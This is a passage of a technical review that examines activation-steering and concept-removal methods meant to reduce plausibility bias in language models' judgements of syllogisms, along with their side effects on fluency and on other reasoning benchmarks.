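| Ministral 3 14B | 49.2 | 86.1 | 50.4 | 69.2 |
| Average | 47.8 | 85.6 | 52.0 | 68.4 |

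The figures are bias-penalised accuracies. If the paper's ratios for these languages are based on the same English scores on letters, plain accuracy after steering averaged about 90% in the high-resource languages and 72% in the low-resource ones.

Transfer to the high-resource languages is good, though not quite as good as the researchers claim. They write that the steered models stay within 5 to 10 points of their English scores, but this is true of three of the six. Qwen3-14B and Ministral fall slightly outside that range, and Mistral-7B drops by almost 21 points.

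Before steering, the average score was higher in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu than in French or Chinese, although the models know the first three languages less well. This can happen because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50, while one that understands the sentences but is swayed by plausibility can score far lower. A steered score close to 50 is therefore poor evidence of reasoning. Mistral-7B averaged 53.0 in the low-resource languages over three rounds of training, with an accuracy of about 55%. The paper reports a score of 56.5 for one round, so the other two must have averaged only about 51. Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, clearly improved in these languages.

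Three of the models also appear in Maraia and colleagues' cross-lingual study. The table compares that study's much simpler centroid method with the Abstractors by plain accuracy.

| Model | English, centroids | English, Abstractors | Nine others, centroids | Nine others, Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 96 | 83 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 98 | 82 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 97 | 72 | 73 |

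The two studies' test sets differ, so a difference of a point or two means little. The Abstractors do better in Gemma and in Mistral on English, but the centroids do about as well everywhere else without a network or a second pass. The newer study also leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, where predicting abstract activations had failed outright, so it is unclear whether the new training would fix that.

### Better than the letters themselves

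The researchers check their interpretation with a figure that they call abstract alignment:

abstract alignment = steered accuracy on ordinary arguments / unsteered accuracy on arguments in letters

They treat the denominator as an upper bound, but in English the ratio exceeds 1 in all six models, from 1.04 in Gemma 3 12B to 1.17 in Gemma 2 9B. If steering only removes the content, a model should do about as well on steered arguments as on arguments that never had any content.

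The models still make many mistakes on arguments written in letters. Mistral-7B accepts every valid argument but also about 30% of the invalid ones. Qwen2.5-7B instead rejects about 28% of valid arguments and accepts 5% of invalid ones. A network that exactly reproduced the activations for these arguments would also reproduce the mistakes. However, Mistral-7B misjudges about 15% of the arguments in letters and only about 3% of the steered ones. Steering must therefore lead it to the right answer on roughly four in five of the arguments it gets wrong in letters.

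In the published scores, the models' bias-penalised accuracy without steering averages 86.4 when letters replace the content of the arguments. Removing the content could therefore account for the rise from 58.1 to 86.4, nearly three quarters of the total gain. The remaining rise, from 86.4 to 97.0, must have another cause.

The researchers attribute the excess to a reduction in noise, and one version of this explanation is sensible. A network that cannot reproduce every detail of its targets will tend to predict an average of the targets for similar arguments, and averaging removes incidental details such as the particular letters in the prompt. If such details cause a model's mistakes on letters, the average may lead to the right answer more reliably than the individual activations.

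But some mistakes may come from an argument's logical form, whatever its content. Suppose a model always accepts "all X are Y, all Z are Y, so all Z are X", which is invalid. Averaging many examples of this form would preserve the mistake. To correct it, the network would have to average them with examples of other invalid forms that the model judges correctly, which requires information about which forms are invalid. Training provides this information by using validity to select the positive and negative targets.

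The alternative explanation is that the network has learned to recognise valid arguments, and that its target gives the model the answer. One of the researchers' experiments supports this. They trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the correct labels to choose between them. All the models then reached about 100% accuracy in the high-resource languages, although they misjudge between 6% and 17% of English arguments written in letters. Imitating the abstract activations could not have raised accuracy that far, so the labels must explain the difference. Centroid steering had shown much the same thing.

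The researchers instead conclude that the single network's remaining errors come entirely from failing to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and they describe its training as a way of sorting the two implicitly. By this description, the new method still has a classifier, now inside the network. The objection to steering by a probe therefore applies to it too, even though nobody supplies a label when the model runs.

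They had reasons for avoiding a separate classifier. They trained a nonlinear one on the same layers, and it was right about 95% of the time in English, somewhat less often in the high-resource languages, and much less often in the low-resource ones unless they added a few training examples from those languages. The Abstractors' results decline in the same order, as one would expect if both depend on the same information about validity. In English, the steered models are slightly more accurate than this classifier. That could mean the language model itself contributes to the accuracy, or merely that a larger network classifies better. Training a plain classifier of the Abstractor's size on the same activations would help to distinguish these explanations.

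### Familiar forms in the test data

Like the probe, the network may have learned only which patterns of "all", "some" and "no" were labelled "valid". This is possible if the test arguments had forms that the network had already seen, and they almost certainly did, because the researchers did not keep logical forms apart when they divided the data. Each of the 24 forms has about 116 arguments, and the chance that a random division puts all of them in the same part is practically zero.

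Counting the patterns more finely leads to the same answer for the valid arguments. The appendix by Valentino and colleagues, which describes the same family of data, lists 27 pairs of premises and 48 conclusions that follow from them. If the new data covers all 48 patterns evenly, each still has about 29 valid arguments. The list does not cover the invalid arguments, and some of their patterns may be rarer.

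Replacing the nouns in the targets with letters makes the test even easier, because two arguments of the same form then have nearly the same text and probably very similar activations. The network therefore never has to predict a really new target. It can do well by recognising one of a few dozen patterns and producing the activation for that pattern or its class.

Other evidence supports a more favourable reading. The Abstractor receives only the model's activations, and after training on English it works well in six other languages, so the model must represent something relevant to validity in a similar way in all of them. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced the internal components that models use for syllogisms and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with world knowledge. An Abstractor might recover the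 result of such a mechanism. But it has so many weights that it could also compute the classification from information about the wording, so its success is weaker evidence than that of a linear probe.

Withholding some logical forms from training would test this, as it would for the probe. To separate the effect of abstraction from that of the labels, the researchers could also train each Abstractor to predict only the activation for the argument's own version in letters. There would be no negative target or selection by validity, so the labels would play no part. If the steered models still scored about 97 on bias-penalised accuracy, the researchers' account would be much stronger. A score near 86, the average on the versions in letters, would mean that the rest of the gain came from the labels. The paper reports neither experiment.

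## Projecting one concept out of another

The Abstractors replace almost everything the model represents at the last token. If plausibility has its own direction, a narrower correction would be to remove the part of the activation along that direction and keep the rest. No syllogism study appears to have done this with plausibility. The evidence on projection comes from other tasks, few of which involve reasoning.

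### Cleaning a vector and removing a direction

Projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it. Let p be the plausibility direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers can use it to clean a steering vector v before they add it:

v′ = v − (v · p) p

h′ = h + α v′

Or they can add nothing and remove the direction from every activation while the model runs:

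h′ = h − λ (h · p) p

λ is the share of the component to remove, so λ = 1 removes all of it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies this formula with λ = 1 at the next-to-last layer.

Suppose activations have two entries, p is (1, 0) and v is (3, 4). Projecting p out of v gives the cleaned vector (0, 4). Two arguments have the same form, but one has a plausible conclusion and the activation (2, 1), while the other has an implausible conclusion and the activation (−1, 1). Adding the cleaned vector gives (2, 5) and (−1, 5), which are as far apart as before. Removing p from the original activations instead turns both into (0, 1).

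Cleaning therefore stops the steering vector from adding a push towards "plausible", but only removal acts on the plausibility that the activation already contains.

### The cost when two directions overlap

In the two main models that Bertolazzi and colleagues study, the validity and plausibility vectors have cosines of 0.48 to 0.64, so removing one direction also removes part of the other. If the cosine is c, projecting plausibility out of the validity vector leaves a vector √(1 − c²) times as long. The new vector also points in a different direction, so adding it moves the activation only 1 − c² times as far along the original validity direction as the original vector would.

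| Cosine | Length left | Movement along the original validity direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 88% | 77% |
| 0.64 | 77% | 59% |

A larger α can compensate when steering with a cleaned vector, but not when removing the concept from the activations, because this removal brings the average "valid" and "invalid" activations closer together, to 88% or 77% of their original distance.

These percentages do not translate directly into accuracy. If the two directions overlap because the model uses a shared signal for both judgements, removing plausibility also removes some information about validity. But part of the overlap may be a by-product of sorting the arguments by a biased model's answers, and removing that part would not lose any information about validity.

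*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision models, projects a concept out of image representations and measures the "collateral damage", which is how much worse a classifier gets on images that never contained the concept. Directions from linear support vector machines separated concepts best, but removing them still did some damage. A similar test for syllogisms could use arguments written in letters, which have no plausible or implausible content. If removing the plausibility direction lowered accuracy on them, the model would have lost something it needs for logic.

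### Which direction to remove

How much of a concept a projection removes depends heavily on how one chooses the direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares two methods of erasing information about correctness from activations. RLACE learns the projection that removes as much of the signal as possible. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats on what is left. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

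| Model | Before | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

One learned direction was enough for RLACE, while INLP left a clear signal in the three larger models after 32 rounds. A likely reason is that a classifier's direction can differ from the direction between the class averages, as in the earlier example, where the averages differed by (2, 1) and the classifier used (0.5, 4). Removing the classifier's direction leaves the averages 83% as far apart as before, so a new classifier can still separate the classes. Removing (2, 1) makes the averages coincide, and then no linear score can differ between the classes on average. (LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is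 the best-known earlier technique for this kind of linear erasure.)

For plausibility, a difference in means is therefore better than a probe's direction. But a vector computed from the plausibility task may not match the effect of a plausible conclusion during the validity task. A safer method would be to compare arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions within the validity task, separately for valid and invalid arguments, and average the two differences. The overlap between that direction and validity is unknown, so projecting it out could remove more or less of validity than the table of cosines indicates.

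Even a perfect linear erasure at one layer may not last. If researchers edit only the last token's activation, later layers can still recover the conclusion's absurdity from the tokens before it.

### Cleaning a vector of a planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested vector cleaning by deliberately adding a confound to the training data. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which steering should make a model include a given concept in its answers. For each concept, they built two training sets of the same size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The basic steering vector was the average activation for the concept minus the mean of all the class averages.

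| Vector | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | Natural mix | 0.565 |
| Mean-based | Skewed to one topic | 0.306 |
| Mean-based, known topic direction removed | Skewed to one topic | 0.583 |
| Label-free method | Skewed to one topic | 0.543 |

With skewed examples, the mean-based vector pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine of 0.849. Removing the topic direction leaves only about 53% of the vector's length, yet the score nearly doubled. The researchers rescale every vector before adding it, so the lost length did not weaken the steering. The planted topic was also unrelated to the concept, which may not be true of plausibility and validity.

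The label-free method needs labels for the concepts but not for the topics. For each class it measures the scatter, which is how widely the activations spread around a common centre in each direction. It then calculates

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other classes)

where S is a class's scatter and r sets how strongly to penalise variation that the other classes share. The method keeps the few directions in which A is largest and projects the steering vector onto them. Suppose the target class has a scatter of 9 in the first entry and 5 in the second, and the other classes average 8 and 1. With r = 1, the differences are 1 and 4. If the method keeps one direction, it keeps the second entry, and the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The first entry varies more, but it varies in every class and so says little about the target.

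These scores measure control over text, not reasoning. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Prompting the model to include the concept worked better than any vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored 0.97 on the full benchmark and the label-free method scored 0.78. The label-free method is also less useful for syllogisms, because researchers who write the arguments know which conclusions are plausible and can balance them from the start.

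### Steering two related traits

Cleaning changes one vector to protect another concept. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted to control two related traits at once. Suppose the traits' directions are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and an activation at (0, 0) should reach position 1 along both. Adjusting it along u₁ and then u₂ gives (1.24, 0.32), while the opposite order gives (1, 0.8). In both cases, the second adjustment moves the activation from 1 to 1.24 along the first direction.

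The researchers avoid this by writing the activation as an amount of each vector plus a remainder at right angles to both:

h = a·u₁ + b·u₂ + rest

The researchers change a and b and then reassemble the activation. If the two vectors are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other, steering with u₁ changes only a. The researchers prove that in this case the order of the two changes does not matter and the conversion loses no information. In the example, setting a and b to 1 gives (1.6, 0.8) in either order.

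This guarantee covers the coordinates but not the model's behaviour. The researchers tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer while reducing its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

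Using separate coordinates recovered 13 points of warmth, but the model remained far less warm than without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues think the two traits are partly inseparable. They also report 42.0 for a version that adds to the coordinates instead of setting them. The geometry cannot explain that gain, because adding an amount to the coordinate a and reassembling the activation is the same as adding that amount of u₁ directly. The steering additions must have differed in size or some other way.

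The same decomposition suggests another way to remove plausibility. With u₁ for validity and u₂ for plausibility, one could set b to the same neutral value for every argument and leave a unchanged. The validity vector would keep its full length, whereas orthogonal projection shortens it. The activation would still vary along the plausibility direction, but only because the validity vector partly points that way. This works only if a plausible conclusion changes b and not a, which nobody has checked.

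### Splitting a vector into parts

Projection requires knowing what to remove. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, look for the unwanted parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a few directions at a time. They proceed in four steps:

1. Pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts, and subtract.
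2. Train the autoencoder on these differences, so that it describes each one as a sum of a few learned directions.
3. Steer the model with each direction and have another language model describe how the answers change.
4. Discard directions that are irrelevant, duplicate others or do not have the effect described.

The researchers applied this to several vectors, including one from safe to unsafe answers. They report that this vector contained components related to refusing requests, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

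The task-difference vector would be a good candidate for this treatment, since it captures every difference between the two kinds of prompt. However, the model answers a syllogism prompt with a single word, so in the third step researchers would have to judge each component by its effect on the four group accuracies instead of by a description of the text.

### Reasoning accuracy after removal

The closest evidence on reasoning concerns language, not plausibility. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed language-specific directions from ten open-weight models as they solved problems in up to 11 languages. To find the directions, they averaged the models' final-token activations for each language on translated mathematics problems and separated what the averages share from the main ways in which they differ. With m₁ to m_r as the directions of difference,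 at right angles to each other and of length 1, the removal is

h′ = h − λ [(h · m₁) m₁ + … + (h · m_r) m_r]

They removed at most 40% of each component in the middle layers and added some back in the upper layers. The table gives average accuracy before and after for four of the models, including those with the smallest and largest gains in mathematics.

| Model | School mathematics (MGSM) | Commonsense (XWinograd) | Knowledge questions (M-MMLU) |
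|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.56 → 80.04 | 83.09 → 84.83 | 71.19 → 71.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.82 → 70.76 | 68.13 → 74.00 | 61.25 → 63.88 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31 → 84.62 | 86.79 → 88.21 | 76.25 → 79.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.69 → 48.19 | 63.93 → 65.49 | 48.50 → 52.50 |

Average accuracy rose in all ten models on all three benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers searched for the strengths that gave the best results, and the range included zero, which leaves the model unchanged. They don't mention using a separate set of problems to choose the strengths. Some of the gains are also tiny in absolute terms. The researchers write that accuracy in Swahili more than doubled in some cases, but the largest relative gain in mathematics is from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 to 16 problems out of 250.

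The trend in three models is more convincing. Math accuracy generally rose as the researchers removed more of the language component and fell when they amplified it. Selecting the best setting could not easily produce such a trend.

Zhao and colleagues also compared removal with further training in Qwen2.5-3B. The unmodified model averaged 55.78% in mathematics. Removal raised this to 59.02% and reinforcement learning raised it to 60.33%, while fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it to 49.09%. The fine-tuning figure is doubtful because the fine-tuned model's accuracy is a multiple of 10% in all 11 languages, which is extremely unlikely with 250 problems per language. The researchers may have tested it on far fewer.

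The main drawback of stronger removal was that the models increasingly replied in English, whatever the language of the question. The share of Thai questions that QwQ-32B answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%, while accuracy rose by more than 10 points. The model may do better at these strengths simply because it has switched to its strongest language. The milder settings in the table mostly avoid this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of mathematics answers in the right language even rose, from 79.75% to 84.44%.

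A school mathematics problem has the same solution in Thai and English, so the language directions need not carry any information about the answer. Plausibility may be harder to remove safely because it overlaps with validity. Removing 40% of the plausibility component at one layer would preserve 92% of the validity vector's length if the cosine between the validity and plausibility vectors is 0.48, and 86% if it is 0.64, but would leave 60% of the difference between plausible and implausible arguments along the plausibility direction.

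## Side effects and transfer to other tasks

Steering for validity, like removing language-specific directions, could have side effects. A model that relies less on world knowledge when it judges syllogisms may also rely less on it where it should, and steering strong enough to change a verdict may make the model's ordinary prose worse. Three of the syllogism studies tested their steered models on other material. The simpler methods usually reduced fluency only slightly, but some of the learned networks reduced it a lot. There is little evidence that better judgement of syllogisms carries over to other reasoning.

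The first three rows of the table come from Valentino and colleagues, the next three from the cross-language study by Maraia and colleagues, and the last from the later work in which Maraia and colleagues trained Abstractors. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher values are worse. The arrows show accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

| Intervention | Models | Rise in perplexity | Other tasks |
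|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8–3.1% | ProntoQA 49.6 → 53.6, Rulebreakers 40.2 → 38.6 |
| Contrastive vector | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6–4.0% | ProntoQA 53.6 → 56.4, Rulebreakers 88.2 → 88.2 |
| Contrastive vector | Gemma 2 9B | 8.6–12.3% | ProntoQA 62.2 → 52.2, Rulebreakers 92.0 → 85.6 |
| Centroids | Four models, 7–9B | 1.8–4.2% | None reported |
| Feed-forward network | The same four | 12–48% | None reported |
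| Rotational network | The same four | 4–23% | None reported |
| Abstractors | Six models, 7–14B | Up to 5% at the chosen strengths, over 10% at α of 0.8 or more | MMMLU: losses, smaller in reasoning subjects than in factual ones |

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, researchers give a model a real text and record the probability that it assigned to each token before seeing it. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one the probability pᵢ, then

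perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models divide text into tokens differently, so perplexities are hard to compare between models, but the relative change within one model is informative.

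Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,000 passages of web text in each of English, Chinese and German, steering each model at the strength that had worked best on syllogisms. They report that perplexity changed by no more than a few per cent. This is true of Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's perplexity rose from 18.95 to 20.58 in English and from 34.00 to 38.17 in Chinese. Gemma also had the α closest to zero of the three models, but the vector's length differs between models, so α alone does not show how strong the steering is.

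On syllogisms, the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, but they must have steered many more tokens here. A 2% rise in perplexity over 1,024 tokens adds about 20 to the total negative log-likelihood. If a single token accounted for that increase, it would have had to become nearly 500 million times less likely. In this respect, the test is harsher than the vector's intended use.

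Because perplexity is averaged over tokens, it can also rise only slightly when a few predictions become much worse. If steering made 10 tokens in every 1,000 a hundred times less likely and left the rest alone, perplexity would rise by only 4.7%. A 4.7% rise could therefore mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions for one token in a hundred, which would matter if those tokens were numbers or the word "not".

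In their cross-language study, Maraia and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Centroid steering raised it by 2% to 4% in each of the four main models. The networks raised it far more, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the feed-forward network increased English perplexity from 6.35 to 9.39. The researchers call the networks' effect "more pronounced, yet still modest", which understates a 48% rise. The feed-forward network also lowered Llama's accuracy on syllogisms.

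The low figure for centroids, a rise of 2%, is hard to interpret. At the chosen strength, this method replaces an activation with one of two constants. If the researchers had done that at every token, the later layers would have received the same activation for every word and could hardly have predicted anything. So either they replaced very few activations, or they shifted all the tokens of an article by the same amount, which would preserve the differences between words. The paper's two definitions of the activation allow both readings. If they replaced only a few, the test gives little evidence of what would happen if the steering continued through a long answer. The researchers also measured fluency in only seven of their ten languages, leaving out Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, where the effect on syllogisms had been least reliable.

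For the Abstractors, Maraia and colleagues measured perplexity on mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, at different strengths (α). At the values that worked best on syllogisms, about 0.4 to 0.6, perplexity rose by at most 5%. It rose by more than 10% only when α reached 0.8. The increase was about equal in all the languages, although they had worried that a network trained on English might pull the model towards English.

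### Deduction with more premises

A model with low perplexity still predicts text well but may not reason well. To test reasoning, Valentino and colleagues applied their syllogism vectors to ProntoQA, a synthetic benchmark in which a model must combine several premises. A typical problem states that Max is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is a herbivore, then asks whether Max is a herbivore. Answers are true or false, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

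Accuracy rose by 4 points in Llama and 2.8 in Qwen, and fell by 10 in Gemma. The researchers do not state how many problems they used, but all their accuracies on ProntoQA and Rulebreakers are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 problems per benchmark. Someone guessing on 500 problems would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% 95% of the time. Llama's scores before and after steering are both in that range, so neither is evidence that it could do the task. Qwen's score started inside the range and ended two points above it.

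If there were 500 problems, Llama gained 20 correct answers and Qwen gained 14. If we treat each model's two runs as independent, these gains are 1.3 and 0.9 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But both runs used the same problems, so an exact test would depend on how many answers changed in each direction, and the paper gives only the totals. Llama's gain would be convincing if the model had corrected 20 wrong answers and lost no right ones, but not if it had corrected 120 and lost 100.

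Gemma's loss of 50 correct answers is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Before steering, Gemma was the only one of the three models that clearly did better than guessing, so it was the only one with much accuracy to lose. Its steered score of 52.2% is no better than guessing. Llama and Qwen seem to have stayed near chance, which is weak support for the researchers' description of the vectors as generalising well to ProntoQA in those two models.

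One possible cause is that steering biases the model towards one answer. The contrastive vector with a positive α, as in Gemma, tends to push the model towards "invalid" on syllogisms. If it also pushed the model towards "false" on ProntoQA, it would raise accuracy on false statements and lower it on true ones. On a balanced test, a strong enough push would bring overall accuracy close to 50%. Measuring accuracy separately on true and false statements would show whether this happens.

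Many ProntoQA problems also use invented nouns, as in "every wumpus is a tumpus". Models have no prior beliefs about these nouns, so reducing the content effect could not help on such problems. If Valentino and colleagues used problems of this kind, any real gain must have come from better deduction or from a change in how often the model gives each answer.

### Rulebreakers and useful world knowledge

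Their other benchmark, Rulebreakers, tests nearly the opposite of a syllogism with an absurd conclusion. It includes inferences that follow a valid logical rule but that a sensible person would not draw. For instance, the premises "Marie is in Lyon or somewhere in France" and "Marie is not in France" imply by form alone (A or B, not B, so A) that Marie is in Lyon. Anyone who knows that Lyon is in France will reject that conclusion. The benchmark also includes ordinary inferences that the model should accept, so a model can't do well by rejecting everything.

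All the measures of content effect count any influence of content as a fault. That is reasonable when the task is to judge formal validity. In the example about Marie, however, a model would do worse if it ignored the meanings of "Lyon" and "France", and an intervention that suppressed content in general could make it do so.

Gemma's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, again about three standard errors if there were 500 problems. Llama's fell by 1.6 points, which is well within chance, and Qwen's did not change. The same vector had lowered Qwen's content effect on syllogisms, so reducing this bias does not always remove useful knowledge. But Qwen had little bias to remove, and the side effects might be larger in a model that needs a larger correction.

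The simpler explanation for Gemma's loss is that the vector disturbed the model in general. Gemma also had the largest rise in perplexity and an even larger loss on ProntoQA, which does not depend on world knowledge in the same way. But the loss is also consistent with the vector suppressing content. Comparing Gemma's accuracy on inferences it should reject with its accuracy on those it should accept would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppressed knowledge would mainly reduce accuracy on the inferences it should reject, while a general disturbance should reduce both.

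All these tests used a fixed α. The researchers did not run K-CAST, their best method for Llama 3.2 3B, on either benchmark. It is hard to predict which way K-CAST would steer the model on a question about Marie, since none of its stored syllogisms would resemble it.

### Reworded syllogisms

The abstract of the cross-language study also claims partial transfer to "out-of-distribution tasks", but Maraia and colleagues report results only for syllogisms. Their closest test uses the reworded arguments, on which steering kept most of its benefit in Qwen. Steering was less robust in Mistral-7B, where rewording lowered unsteered accuracy by only half a point, from 63.95% to 63.44%, but lowered accuracy with centroid steering from 92.45% to 86.88%. The rewording therefore mainly weakened the steering, probably because the probe misclassified more arguments.

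The figures for Gemma are unusable. All four of its accuracies on reworded English arguments match the ten-language averages in the appendix to two decimal places, presumably because one set replaced the other by mistake.

### Exam questions

Maraia and colleagues tested models steered by Abstractors on MMMLU, a translated collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They divided the subjects into factual (such as high school geography, college biology and world history) and reasoning (such as abstract algebra and formal logic). They expected steering to harm performance more on factual subjects, because the Abstractors push activations towards those of arguments without content.

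Factual accuracy fell sharply as α rose. Accuracy fell less in the reasoning subjects, and often less still in formal logic. The paper presents these results in charts, without a table of accuracies. The Abstractors raised accuracy on syllogisms to about 97%, but the paper reports no gains in the reasoning subjects, even in formal logic, the exam subject closest to syllogisms.

Accuracy may have fallen less in the reasoning subjects because it started closer to chance, although the researchers take the difference between the two groups as confirmation that the intervention specifically affects memory for facts. With four options, guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 80% in geography can fall by 55 points before it reaches that level, whereas one that scores 40% in abstract algebra can fall by only 15. If steering halved the model's advantage over guessing in both subjects, accuracy would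 fall by 27.5 points in geography and 7.5 in algebra, though the damage would be equally severe. Dividing each loss by the unsteered model's advantage over guessing would give a fairer comparison.

Some loss is also likely because the networks learned to produce activations typical of syllogisms, and these largely replace the original activation at the last token. On an exam question, the original activation helps the model choose between A, B, C and D, a choice that has no equivalent in a syllogism.

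### Why a vector fails on some inputs

Other steering research, including the earlier study of 40 datasets, suggests that uneven results are normal. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors with seven types of prompt. Every type had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, and no type was clearly best.

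Braun and colleagues also found that they could predict how well a steering vector works. The vector is the average of the individual differences between positive and negative activations, and it works better the more closely those differences agree in direction. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which keeps the first component, which they share, and loses the larger second component, on which they disagree. The cosine between (1, 2) and (1, −2) is −0.6, so Braun and colleagues would expect steering with this vector to be unreliable.

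The contrastive vector for syllogisms may have this problem, because the two kinds of mistake it combines need steering in opposite directions. Valentino and colleagues could check this by comparing the activation differences for each kind of mistake. If the differences are similar within each kind but not between the two, two vectors would be better than one.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines why steering fails on particular prompts. It takes the prompts on which steering did not produce the target word and groups them by properties of their activations. In the most common group, which accounted for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation lay on the opposite side from the steering direction. The study attributes this to missing knowledge, meaning that the model did not represent the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures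 occurred where the model was very sensitive to small disturbances and steering had almost no effect in the intended direction. These percentages are rough because the groups were only moderately distinct.

Increasing α does not solve the first problem. Suppose a model answers "valid" when the first entry of an activation is positive, and the steering vector is (1, 0). With α = 2, a valid argument at (−3, 1) moves to (−1, 1), and the model still rejects it. With α = 4, it moves to (1, 1), and the model accepts it. But an invalid argument at (−2, 1), correctly rejected before steering, then moves to (2, 1), and the model wrongly accepts it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this variation in the required strength among its hypotheses for why steering fails.

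Another of its hypotheses is that a vector also changes features entangled with the intended one, and that this risk grows with steering strength. The perplexity results for the Abstractors fit this, since stronger steering worsened perplexity more. Transfer may also suffer if activations are arranged differently for different kinds of input, because a direction that separates right from wrong answers on syllogisms might then represent something else on ProntoQA. Nobody has compared the syllogism direction with a ProntoQA direction in the models that Valentino and colleagues steered, although a second contrastive vector would be straightforward to compute from Gemma's ProntoQA answers, which included plenty of both right and wrong ones.

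### Long answers and everyday arguments

The tests so far cover text prediction, true-or-false deduction, exam questions and a few hundred inferences that depend on world knowledge, none of which requires the steered model to write at length. Perplexity doesn't measure how errors build up in long outputs, because the model always receives the real preceding text, however badly it predicted it. When a model writes out its reasoning, every mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. If steering gave each token a 0.1% chance of a serious error, a 1,000-token solution would contain at least one in 63% of cases. Neither Valentino and colleagues nor Maraia and colleagues tested steering on written step-by-step reasoning, so the size of this problem is unknown.

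The effect of steering on everyday arguments is also untested. People leave premises unstated, and many good arguments are not formally valid. If the street is wet and the neighbours are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, although the conclusion does not follow by form alone. A model steered to judge only form might reject this inference as a fallacy. Much of the reasoning in science and healthcare is of this kind, and Valentino and colleagues mention both as areas where the effects of steering still need study. Maraia and colleagues say they have not tested open-ended reasoning or other kinds of logic.

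Maraia and colleagues point out that users can switch the Abstractors off for tasks that need factual knowledge. This works if someone knows in advance what the task will be. An automatic switch would have to identify the task from the input, as CAST did in its original form, and none of the syllogism studies tested one on a mixture of tasks. A geography question would be fairly easy to classify, but the argument about Marie would be much harder, because it looks like a logic exercise and whether the model should ignore facts about Lyon depends on what the user wants to find out.

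## Better reasoning or a shifted answer threshold

A push towards "false" could explain why steering made Gemma 2 9B worse on ProntoQA, and a similar push towards one answer could explain some of the improvements on syllogisms. A model that answers "valid" too rarely becomes more accurate if a vector makes it give that answer more often, even if it is no better at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

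### One score and one threshold

At its last layer, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Its verdict depends on the score for "valid" minus the score for "invalid". Apart from a final rescaling, this difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's activation h:

s = w · h + b

The model answers "valid" if s is above zero. If researchers add αv to the activation at this point, the new score is

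s′ = w · (h + αv) + b = s + α(w · v)

The extra term, α(w · v), is the same for every argument, so adding it has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to −α(w · v). Some arguments cross the threshold, but their ranking by score stays the same.

Suppose a model's score is validity + 1.2 × plausibility, where validity and plausibility are each +1 or −1. The table gives the scores of the four combinations under different interventions.

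| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | CE | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 50% | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Add 0.3 to every score | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 75% | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Add 2.5 to every score | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 0 | 3 of 4 |
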